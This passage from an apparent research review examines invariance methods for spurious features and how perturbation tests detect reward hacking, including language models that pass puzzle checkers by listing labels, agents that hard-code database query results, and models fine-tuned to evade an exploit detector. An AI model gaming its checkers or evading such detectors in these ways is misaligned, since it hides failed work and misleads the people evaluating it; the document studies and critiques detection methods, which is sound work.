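The left side is the average squared prediction, and the right side is the average of the prediction times the label. The rule that ignores color, a = b = 0.8, satisfies this equation for every β. But the rule a = 0.956, b = 0.294 also satisfies it for every β, and practical IRM selects this rule because its training loss is lower.

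Both sides of the equation are linear in β. If they are equal at two values of β, they are equal at all values, so adding more environments of this type cannot eliminate the bad rule. It can only change which rule has the lower training loss. Kamath and colleagues report that practical IRM picks the same bad rule no matter how many environments with β below 0.28 are added. It picks the correct rule only if the average β in training is between 0.29 and 0.71.

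Exact IRM excludes the bad rule because it checks each prediction separately. When both features indicate +1, the bad rule predicts 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. When color disagrees, it predicts 0.294, and the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The rule is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. The simplified condition tests only whether scaling all the predictions up or down together would help, and in that test the two errors cancel. Here, giving the invariance penalty more weight increases the reliance on color.

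Huh and Baidya argue in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* that exact IRM ties the average label to a fixed function of the prediction, whereas the simplified version ties together two averages that can both change between environments. Their alternative requires the average of the prediction times the label to be equal across environments. In the two-bit problem, the right side of the equation above then cannot change with β, which forces a = b and removes color. They prove that in linear problems the alternative removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious features. It therefore fixes the simplified condition, but its guarantee needs as many environments as IRM's.

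When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did less badly than expected from the algebra, but it no longer had an advantage over ERM.

A method that demands exact invariance may reject everything useful, because real samples never match the intended probabilities perfectly. In one calculation by Kamath and colleagues, shape's error rate was 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 percent in three environments instead of 25 percent in each, and color's rates changed by similarly small amounts. Practical IRM, with its condition enforced exactly, then predicted zero for everything. A tester who required identical pass rates in every patched environment would likewise fail honest agents, so any usable test needs a tolerance.

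A rule can be invariant and still have an error rate that varies across environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant rules. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a higher loss in some environments and a lower loss in others. If the second rule has the lower loss in every training environment, exact IRM chooses it, even though its worst-case loss is higher than the first rule's.

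### Data that nobody has divided into environments

All these methods require a record of which environment each example came from. Developers often have only pooled data from unknown conditions, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning invariance from such data is impossible in general without further assumptions or information.

Their example has two features that agree with the label 75 and 85 percent of the time in the pooled data. The data could have come from two environments where the first feature is right 75 percent of the time in both, while the second is right 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. The same data could also have come from two environments where the second feature is right 85 percent of the time in both, while the first is right 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. The invariant feature in the first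 case is the spurious feature in the second. Both cases produce exactly the same pooled data, including how often the features agree with each other, so no algorithm can tell from the pooled data alone which feature is invariant.

Colored MNIST follows the first history, with shape as the first feature and color as the second. Lin and colleagues built a variant that follows the other history. They compared ERM, IRM with the correct division into environments, and EIIL, which infers a division using a model trained by ERM. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

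| Method | Division into environments | Shape invariant, color spurious | Color invariant, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | Inferred | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Given | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL does well on the first dataset because the ERM model relies on color, which is the spurious feature there. It also treats color as spurious in the second dataset, where color is the feature it should keep.

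When the data do not come divided into environments, side information such as the time or place of each observation can be used to divide them. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this information to search for a split that makes spurious features look unstable. The side information must add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known, and it must allow, for every spurious feature, some split under which that feature varies. In a smile-recognition task where gender was the spurious cue, ZIN's accuracy on the worst test condition was 47.6 percent with one extra annotation per picture and 67.3 percent with seven. IRM reached 75.0 percent when given gender itself.

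A company with a large archive of agent runs faces the same problem. If it did not record the grader version or the source of each task, it may be unable to tell which signs of success are spurious, however many runs it has. Separating successful runs from failed ones would not create valid environments, because splitting by the label violates the first condition. Recording software versions and dates takes little effort and could make a later comparison possible.

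### Better results under stronger assumptions

Not every invariance method needs as many environments as IRM. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) assume that the variances and correlations of the spurious features also differ randomly between environments. In each round, their algorithm takes a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose variances and correlations, given the label, match across the group. A spurious combination may match by chance in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in the next.

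Each round shrinks the number of remaining spurious features by a constant factor, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of their original number. If each round halved them, a thousand would be gone after about ten rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM can fail in this setting unless there are more environments than spurious features. But the method needs a stronger assumption than IRM's, namely that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment for a given label.

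IRM also has guarantees with limited data. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, studied linear and polynomial problems in which some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. In these problems, IRM gets close to the right predictor with a finite number of examples, while ERM stays biased even with infinitely many. However, the guarantee assumes a number of environments that grows like nᵖ, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. For ten inputs and degree two, that is on the order of a hundred environments. If only the mix of inputs changes, and their relation to the label stays the same, both methods approach the same answer and neither has a clear advantage.

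Even with enough environments and data, finding an invariant predictor may take too much computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables gives the same useful linear prediction in two environments, even when the exact variances and correlations in both are known. A method that always answered this question quickly would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains NP-hard when the data determine the right answer. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different, unproven hardness assumption, and in their simulations the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search.

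These are worst cases, and both papers describe structures that make the search easier. The difficulty also lies in searching through all the sets. To check one set in two environments, the analyst only has to fit two regressions and compare them.

### Auditing one strategy or training a new one

The theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues are about searching for a strategy that scores well in every environment, as a developer does when training an agent in patched environments, for example with an altered verifier. An auditor already has a strategy and wants to know whether it survives a change, so the theorems don't imply that an auditor would need 1,001 patches for a task with a thousand spurious features.

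One well-chosen patch can be enough to expose a fixed exploit. If an agent's solution is a table of answers to the five visible tests, replacing those tests exposes it, no matter how many other irrelevant features the task has. In the example with cows and camels, two countries were too few to stop a learner from choosing the sum of greenness and brightness. Once the learner had chosen it, pictures from one suitable third country would reveal the mistake.

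However, no finite number of patches can rule out exploits. For any list of test dates, there is a program that counts days correctly for every pair on the list and returns zero for all others. An auditor who can see only the answers to those tests cannot distinguish it from one that counts correctly for every pair of dates. Reading the code might help, but that is a different kind of evidence from test answers.

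Suppose an auditor draws environments at random, and each run shows clearly whether the strategy does its job. If a fixed strategy passes 59 runs in a row, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that it would fail in fewer than 5 percent of environments drawn the same way. The number of runs needed does not depend on how complicated the strategy is.

When a strategy has been selected for its performance on the sampled environments, the number needed does depend on how many alternatives were available. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, work out how many random environments a learner needs to find a classifier that does acceptably well in nearly all others. They assume only that some available classifier does acceptably well everywhere. The answer depends mainly on the *domain shattering dimension*, the size of the largest collection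 of environments that the available classifiers can split in every possible way, doing well on any chosen part and badly on the rest. If the classifiers can split a large collection this way, success on the sampled environments is weak evidence of success on the others. They also show that the dimension is finite whenever ordinary learning from a single environment is possible, and that it can be much smaller than the usual measure of a model's flexibility.

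Both guarantees cover only environments drawn from the same distribution as the sample. A strategy that fails in one environment in a thousand has a 94 percent chance of passing all 59 tests. That failure rate may be acceptable if the environments it meets in use are random, but an agent under strong optimization may seek out the rare conditions in which an exploit increases its reward, as the cars that blocked the on-ramps did.

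An audit can also unintentionally turn into training. If a developer discards every agent that fails the patches and retrains until one passes, the patches have helped select that agent, so its success on them is weaker evidence than if it had been chosen without them. The developer can reduce this problem by holding back some patches until the final agent is ready, and by replacing them once their results have influenced another round of training.

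## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training in practice?

Researchers who compare invariance methods with ordinary training have to decide which data to use for choosing a model and which to hold back. That decision turned out to matter more than the choice of method. In most comparisons since 2020, careful ordinary training has done about as well as the alternatives, although researchers seriously dispute whether the comparisons were fair.

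### DomainBed

*Domain generalization* is the task of predicting well in environments that are absent from training. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms for it, but had tested them on different data, with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed called DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM (ordinary training on the pooled data) and IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

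When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, ERM got 67.0 percent of test pictures right on average, IRM 66.0 percent, and the best algorithm 67.2 percent. On the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, ERM scored 47.2 percent and IRM 47.9 percent. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings.

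Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, which means training on copies of each picture that have been randomly cropped, flipped, recolored or occasionally turned gray. They think of augmentation as removing features, since a network trained on the same animal in several tints is less likely to rely on tint. If the alterations happen to change the spurious feature, ordinary training may produce a network that ignores it, without any invariance penalty. They allow that rival methods might gain as much from the same techniques, so their result is mostly a criticism of earlier comparisons, which had tested new methods against a weak version of ERM.

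### The same networks, chosen differently

Every algorithm has settings to choose, such as the weight λ that IRM gives to invariance. DomainBed includes three ways of choosing them, and their effect is clearest on Colored MNIST. In that dataset, color predicts the label well in training but is wrong 90 percent of the time in the test environment. The table shows percent accuracy in that test environment.

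| Data that guided the choice of settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training environments | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Examples from the test environment | 30.0 | 65.2 |

A classifier that follows only color would score 10 percent, so IRM had no advantage under the first two methods. Yet the first and third methods chose from the same 20 trained IRM models. One of these models relied mostly on shape, but the first method did not select it because color predicts the label better than shape does in training. The second method fails because it leaves out one of Colored MNIST's two training environments, so IRM has only one environment and nothing to compare it to.

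Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third method a valid way to benchmark, because it uses data from the supposedly unseen environment. They conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a way of choosing its settings. Even with the third method, IRM averaged only slightly higher than ERM over the seven datasets (69.2 against 68.9 percent), and ERM's average was nearly two points higher on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST.

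The problem persists in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which tested several methods for correcting models that rely on spurious features. Validation scores were consistently higher than test results, and on a task of recognizing blond hair, the setting chosen using those scores generalized worse than another that was tried. One cause is that validation data may contain very few examples in which the spurious feature misleads. If there are only two, a model that guesses at random between two answers has a 25 percent chance of getting both right, and a search over 20 independent models of this kind has a 99.7 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

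### Six small problems

When a method fails on an image dataset, it is unclear whether the task was impossible. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) therefore wrote six small problems with known answers in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. Each problem has five invariant features, five spurious ones and, by default, three training environments with 10,000 examples each. For the test, they shuffled the spurious features among the examples, so that only a predictor that ignored them would do well. An "oracle" trained on data with the spurious features already shuffled shows what performance is achievable.

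The table gives test errors averaged over the three environments. The AND-mask method changes a model only in directions that reduce the error in most of the environments.

| Problem | ERM | IRM | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression from causes and effects (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels (percent wrong) | 42 | 45 | 44 | 0 |
| Small invariant signal, large spurious one (percent wrong) | 48 | 49 | 34 | 0 |

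IRM does fairly well on the first problem, which resembles the example with X1 and X2 that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate it, but does no better than ERM on the second and third. The remaining three problems are versions of these with the features mixed together. On the mixed version of the third problem, AND-mask also loses most of its advantage.

The failures have different causes. In the cow problem, the numbers that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that describe the background. A perfect classifier exists, but it needs very large weights on the animal, which ordinary optimization is slow to reach. Adding environments did not fix this, and ERM still did better than IRM. In the third problem, adding environments did help. IRM came close to the oracle with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features, as expected from the theorem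 of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Aubin and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on data in which the spurious features were still predictive. This way of choosing may have caused some of the errors, as in DomainBed, but it can't explain all of them, because the same procedure gave good results on the first problem.

### Do causal features travel better?

IRM might fail because it finds stable features poorly, even if those features would be useful. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) chose the features by hand instead of using an algorithm to find them. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several populations. They used published research to sort each task's features by how plausibly those features cause the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking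 as causes. They put obesity in a wider group of "arguably causal" features, because insulin treatment can also raise a patient's weight. They counted high blood pressure as an effect.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the best accuracy in new populations, up to statistical error. The causal models' accuracy also dropped at least as much between the old and new populations. In seven tasks, the models limited to clear causes did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could identify features that were effects of the outcome, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new populations.

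They also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training populations. None did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP, the statistical method that tests every set of variables for stability, identified any causes in only one of the six tasks they applied it to.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposedly causal features were not stable. In the income task, birthplace and race, which Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes, were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations. For many features they had not classed as causes, that relation barely changed. Unmeasured influences on the outcome or mistakes in the classification could explain this. In either case, the models that used all features had more stable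 information.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulation:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, a and b are fixed weights, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1 in the test, the model with all features wins. If s becomes −1, the model that uses only x wins. A little algebra shows where the order changes. Suppose x and r are independent with mean zero. The error from r is then proportional to (1 − s)² for the model with all features and to s² for the model that ignores r. The first is smaller whenever s is above one half. The relation between r and the outcome must therefore lose more than half its strength before ignoring r pays off. (The equation also makes r an input to y, so the simulation is really about stability and not about causation.)

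The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. In their own simulations, too, causal features did better only under a strong shift. The reply explains their result well, but it does not give practitioners a method. If informed researchers cannot tell from the literature which features will be stable, practitioners will find it hard to follow advice to use the stable ones.

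### Benchmarks without a reversal

A better argument for invariance methods is that most benchmarks never test whether a model relies on spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves observed that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. A cartoon of a dog is harder to recognize than a photograph, but nothing in it suggests a different animal. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with deliberate spurious correlations, makes the same criticism of a popular set of satellite images. The test pictures in that set come from later years than the training pictures, but they do not reverse the correlations found in training.

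Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turned this complaint into a test of the benchmarks. They prove that a benchmark able to reveal reliance on spurious features should not show strong *accuracy on the line*, the pattern in which models with higher accuracy under ordinary conditions also have higher accuracy under changed ones. Many benchmarks do show this pattern, and some researchers take it to mean that spurious features do little harm in practice. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the main condition a benchmark must meet to reveal such reliance, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse, or become much weaker relative to the noise, in the test.

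In Colored MNIST, a network that follows color beats one that follows shape in training but does much worse in the test. If color had predicted the label in the test as it did in training, the network using the color shortcut would have scored higher in the test too.

According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used collection, and found accuracy on the line in many of them. The article contrasts these with a dataset of collapsed-lung X-rays in which many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model learned to look for the tube, so it would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis.

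Average accuracy can also hide groups of examples on which the usual pattern reverses, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such groups and found some, sometimes containing more than half of the test set. A search like this is likely to find a few groups by chance, so their size is the more convincing part of the evidence.

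Invariance methods do much better on benchmarks that have a reversal. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) compares ERM with IRM and several later variants, and modifies the penalty to also cover imagined environments more extreme than the real ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and its last row shows the variant with the best average, a Bayesian version of IRM with one of the modified penalties. Color is a spurious cue in the first two datasets. The third mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the fourth combines four collections of photographs.

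| Method | Colored digits | Colored clothing | Photos to sketches | Photo collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRM | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Bayesian IRM, new penalty | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

The gains are very large on the first two datasets and absent or negligible on the others. Ye (2022) had already found in *OoD Bench* that algorithms that do well on one of these two kinds of change tend to be limited on the other. The first two figures for colored digits are close to those DomainBed obtained when it used test data to choose settings (30.0 and 65.2), so the selection problem may not have gone away.

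Yoshida and Slavakis also found that IRM's penalty can fall almost to zero in training while test accuracy stays below that of their variants. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of invariance outside the training environments. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) reports a similar pattern in many other algorithms, which achieve invariance across the training environments but not in new ones.

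The defenders are right that a benchmark can't test what invariance methods are designed to do unless a correlation reverses. But if natural changes rarely reverse a correlation, then these mild benchmarks are realistic, and ERM is a sensible default for most prediction problems. This argument is weaker for exploits, because optimizing a flawed score tends to lead an agent into situations where the score is misleading.

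### Whether more data removes the problem

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Some AI safety researchers have argued that it does not, even with unlimited and varied data.

Their argument concerns causes that the data do not record. Suppose a model must judge from test results alone whether a program counts days correctly. In the earlier example, 95 percent of the programmers' passing programs were correct, but only 67 percent of the agent's. Trained on equal numbers of passing programs from each source, the model learns that a passing program is correct 81 percent of the time, which is wrong for both. More examples in the same proportions would only make the 81 percent estimate more precise. Adding programs from the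 setting where the model will be used helps only if it makes the mix in training match the mix in use.

A large model can use the code as well as the test result, so it can infer from the style who wrote the code and give a different answer for each author. Varied data help because they contain more clues to the missing cause, authorship. But style is only correlated with authorship, and the inference would fail if an agent learned to write like a programmer. Without a record of who wrote the code, or a chance to intervene, the model cannot verify that it has inferred the right cause.

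Another objection is that language models in particular may not need to discover causes from statistics, because they are trained on countless explanations of what causes what. People also learn most of their science from books, not from their own experiments. Models do seem able to learn causes this way, but they can still use a shortcut whenever it improves their predictions. In the earlier example, ERM relied on X2 because X2 improved its predictions.

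Further training in the new setting may correct the mistakes that appear there, but it could equally replace one local correlation with another. Agents can act, which lets them break correlations that a passive predictor can only observe. But the maze experiments of Suau and colleagues showed that an agent's settled habits can also create new correlations.

For the models tested, the experimental evidence supports the pessimists. Li (2023), in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, added a transparent watermark to the test pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Vision models ranging from a modest network to large foundation models treated the watermark as a sign of a carton. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, and for one common network it fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. A large model can therefore keep a shortcut that nobody had noticed in a dataset researchers had used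 for years. Today's models are far larger, so how much they rely on such cues remains unsettled.

### What a comparison of exploit detectors needs

An exploit detector has settings too, such as how large a drop in score should trigger an alarm. If a developer tunes that threshold only on runs without exploits, a setting that never raises an alarm will look best, just as selecting networks by their accuracy in the training environments favored those that relied on color. Proper tuning requires validation cases in which the agent is known to have exploited a flaw. Environments with planted flaws can supply some of these.

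The same applies to ranking detectors. Suppose one detector never flags anything, while another catches 80 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. On a benchmark of 1,000 honest runs, the first is right every time and the second 98 percent of the time, so the useless detector ranks first. If 100 of the 1,000 runs are exploits, the first is right 90 percent of the time and the second about 96 percent.

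Accuracy on the line is also a reason to check the patched environments. If the agents that score highest in the original environment also score highest in the patched one, perhaps none of them relied on the flaw, or perhaps the patch missed it. Either way, the comparison is little help in judging which detector is better. The known exploits used for tuning should also differ in kind from those used for the final ranking. Otherwise a detector tuned to catch tables of test answers might come first because the ranking contains more such tables.

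## How well do perturbation tests detect exploits?

To run a perturbation test, a tester has to know that some change should not affect legitimate success. The tester can prove this for a logic puzzle but can only estimate it for an essay graded by a language model, where the results so far are much less clear.

### Renaming the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal logical rule that explains the labels. An automatic checker accepts any answer that gives the right label to every train in the puzzle.

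In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But the checker also accepts "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound," which only repeats the labels.

*Isomorphic Perturbation Testing* distinguishes the rule from the list by testing the same answer on a renamed copy of the puzzle. The trains and cars get new names (train0 becomes t1, for example), but their colors and other attributes stay the same. The rule still works because t1 has a red car. The list fails because it doesn't mention t1. Helff and colleagues call an answer a reward shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. Such an answer is a specification exploit because the flaw is in the checker.

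Renaming is about as clean as a perturbation test can be. A train's name has nothing to do with its direction, so no correct rule can depend on names, and a single renaming exposes any answer that does. The test also catches lists that look like rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train was eastbound if it had one of several cars, but it identified the cars by their individual names.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty. The main comparison is between models trained with and without reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, a method now standard for reasoning models. None of the eight models trained without it produced any shortcuts. GPT-5 mini, which presumably had such training, produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier ten levels and 458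 in the harder ten.

More reasoning also helped GPT-5 mini solve puzzles with a real rule. The share it solved this way rose from about 55 to 68 to 80 percent as reasoning effort increased from low to high, a gain of roughly three such solutions for every additional shortcut. One small model, GPT-5 nano, produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, but difficulty still matters when it is excluded. The other models produced about 4 shortcuts in the easier half of the puzzles and 128 in the harder half.

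GPT-5 nano's results also show how misleading the original checker can be. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, the model found a real rule 3 percent of the time and used a shortcut 74 percent of the time. Without the renaming, it would have ranked well above the full GPT-5, which passed about 50 percent of the time, almost always with real rules.

Comparisons of finished models give mixed evidence that this kind of training causes shortcuts. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones had this training. Two open models, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, definitely had it and produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

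Helff and colleagues ran a more convincing, controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the checker with renaming. They then scored both copies with both checkers, on a scale up to 10. The first copy's two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points by step 500. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. Only the checker used in training differed, so the flaw in the original checker caused the shortcuts.

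The test can miss shortcuts that use the trains' attributes, because the renaming leaves those unchanged. A model could describe each eastbound train in enough detail to single it out, for example as the one with a short red car and a long blue one, and join the descriptions with "or." The resulting rule would still just list the eastbound trains, as the original shortcut did, but it would pass the test.

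The study also covers only train puzzles, and OpenAI has since released successors to the GPT-5 models. A public leaderboard, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, uses the same test. Some other tasks have a similar symmetry. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so moving two dates forward by 400 years never changes the number of days between them. A tester could shift the dates in the day-counting task and compare the program's two answers without knowing the right one. A program that only looked up the five test answers would fail this check, but one that always returned zero would pass, so a test of this kind should also require the answer to pass in the original environment.

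### Altered copies of a database

*EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into a training reward. The agent receives a database and the result of a hidden query, and must write a query that gives the same result. It can easily cheat by writing a query that just prints the result it was shown.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues run the agent's query on altered copies of the database that the agent never sees. Each copy is missing 30 percent of the rows of every table that has at least 20. In the tasks where the agent works in Python instead of SQL, a database language, they also rescale the numbers. The reward is

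[1 + 0.5 · (1 − turns used / turns allowed)] · (lowest agreement with the hidden query on any copy)

The first factor is a bonus for finishing early. The second uses the lowest agreement across the copies, so high agreement on one copy can't offset low agreement on another.

Liu and colleagues also discard any task whose hidden query returns the same result in every copy. Suppose the query returns the name of the oldest customer, and that customer's row survives every deletion. An agent could then earn the full reward by printing the name. This is the problem of environments that are too similar, and Liu and colleagues can solve it by checking each task in advance because they know the hidden query.

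An agent trained on the flawed reward, without the copies, stopped querying the database and hard-coded every answer. Its accuracy on 208 new tasks was 16.8 percent, lower than the untrained model's 28.1 percent. A model trained with the copies reached 46.1 percent.

The copies would still miss some forms of hard-coding. Suppose the hidden query selects all orders above $100, and the agent submits a query that selects orders 3, 17 and 41, which are the only orders above that amount. Deleting rows never adds an order above $100, and the order numbers stay the same, so the agent's query returns the right rows in every copy. Renumbering the orders would expose the hard-coding, much as renaming exposes the lists of trains.

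### Bullet points and paraphrases

The Evaluator Stress Test by Akter and colleagues deals with a harder case, in which a language model judges free text and may reward headings and bullet points. When they trained a model against GPT-4 as a fixed judge, the correlation between GPT-4's grades and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints.

For each answer, the test generates five versions with different formatting but the same content, and five with reworded content but the same formatting. It measures how far the grade drops on average in each case and calculates

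G = format drop / (format drop + content drop + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, and flag an answer if G exceeds 0.6.

They illustrate the test with two answers that the judge graded almost equally, at 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10. Human raters gave the first 5.1 and the second 7.9. The table shows the formula's results for these answers and for two invented ones.

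| Answer | Format drop | Content drop | G | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their example of gaming | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 | Yes |
| Their example of a good answer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No |
| Invented: rewording raises the grade more | 0.31 | −0.40 | −3.44 | No |
| Invented: almost nothing affects the grade | 0.02 | 0.00 | About 1 | Yes |

So G does not always lie between 0 and 1, even in their own example. If the judge grades the reworded versions higher than the original, the content drop is negative and the formula divides by too small a number. This does no harm in their example, because 1.63 is still above the threshold. But in the third row the denominator is negative, so the test misses an answer that depends on formatting exactly as much as the first one.

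Treating negative drops as zero would fix this, but not the fourth row. G measures only the relative size of the two drops, so it can be high when both are negligible. This could easily happen to honest answers, because the reworded versions are supposed to keep the same meaning, and a consistent judge should give them about the same grade.

Akter and colleagues also prove that if G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge overrates the answer on average by at least τ/(1 − τ) times the content drop, minus an allowance of up to 0.15 for imperfect rewriting. For their example of gaming, with τ = 0.6 and the full allowance, this lower bound is 1.5 × (−0.12) − 0.15 = −0.33, which is negative and so doesn't show that the judge overrated the answer.

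A more basic problem is that a clear, accurate answer with helpful headings may also lose points when someone removes the headings. The loss shows that the judge rewards headings, but not whether the answer deserved its grade.

### Checking the perturbations

Even with a perfect formula, a perturbation test would need rewrites that keep the original's meaning. Akter and colleagues check this automatically in two ways. One check requires a similarity score above 0.85. The other uses a textual entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, and requires a probability above 0.7 in both directions. About 94 percent of the format changes pass.

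The test wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of honest answers when the perturbations passed the audits and 18.3 percent when they failed. In another 23 cases, the perturbations passed but human raters thought the meaning had changed, and the test's scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human labels. The study's most useful practical lesson is probably that a perturbation that accidentally damages the content makes an honest answer look like an exploit. Stricter audits cut the false alarms to 3.1 percent, but the share of exploits caught also fell, from 78.6 to 71.3 percent.

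Akter and colleagues combine the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks whether the judge's grades are drifting away from human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are exploits) with recall (the share of exploits that are flagged). They tested the detectors on 1,200 answers labeled by people, of which 205, or about 17 percent, were exploits. The three detectors together reach an F1 of 0.734, and removing the stress test lowers it to 0.694. With the stress test, the detectors catch roughly nine more exploits and raise seven fewer false alarms.

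This improvement is real but modest, and the headline figures make the detector look slightly better than it is. The 74.2 percent precision and 78.6 percent recall in the abstract are identical to the results for summaries graded by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge in the paper's main table. The overall figures, given in an appendix, are 71.7 percent precision and 75.2 percent recall, which match the F1 of 0.734.

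The detector seems to generalize to new kinds of rewriting. When Akter and colleagues tested it with changes they had not used to develop it, such as reordering sentences or making the tone more casual, F1 fell only to 0.709. The detector did worse against models fine-tuned to evade it, with recall falling from 78.6 to 68.7 percent and the false alarm rate rising from 5.1 to 12.3 percent.

### What the reinforcement-learning figures measure

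Akter and colleagues also report that the Evaluator Stress Test achieved 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall in reinforcement learning, on 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled. If these figures came from perturbing environments, they would be the best available evidence that perturbation tests work on agents.

The precision and recall in the 2026 paper appear to come from six detectors, none of which changes the environment to see whether the agent still succeeds. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures on the same number of labeled episodes and attributed them to these detectors, which the appendix of the 2026 paper also describes. One compares the reward with the true objective, and another checks for a falling correlation between the two. The other four look for odd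 reward statistics, unusual action sequences, implausible scores, and tampering with the code that computes the reward.

The appendix also reports F1 with each detector removed. Removing the one that compares reward with the true objective lowers F1 from 0.800 to 0.758, and removing the correlation detector lowers it to 0.759. Removing any of the other four lowers it by at most 0.013. The two most useful detectors both require a measurement of the intended outcome, which testers usually lack.

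Akter and colleagues report that their framework recognized the exploit in the boat-racing game CoastRunners with a confidence of 0.89. The framework compared the checkpoints the boat collected with its progress toward finishing the race. Anybody who knows that the boat never finishes can make that comparison without a perturbation test, so the 0.89 doesn't show whether changing the physics of a simulation exposes exploits.

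### Held-out tests and a judge that reads code

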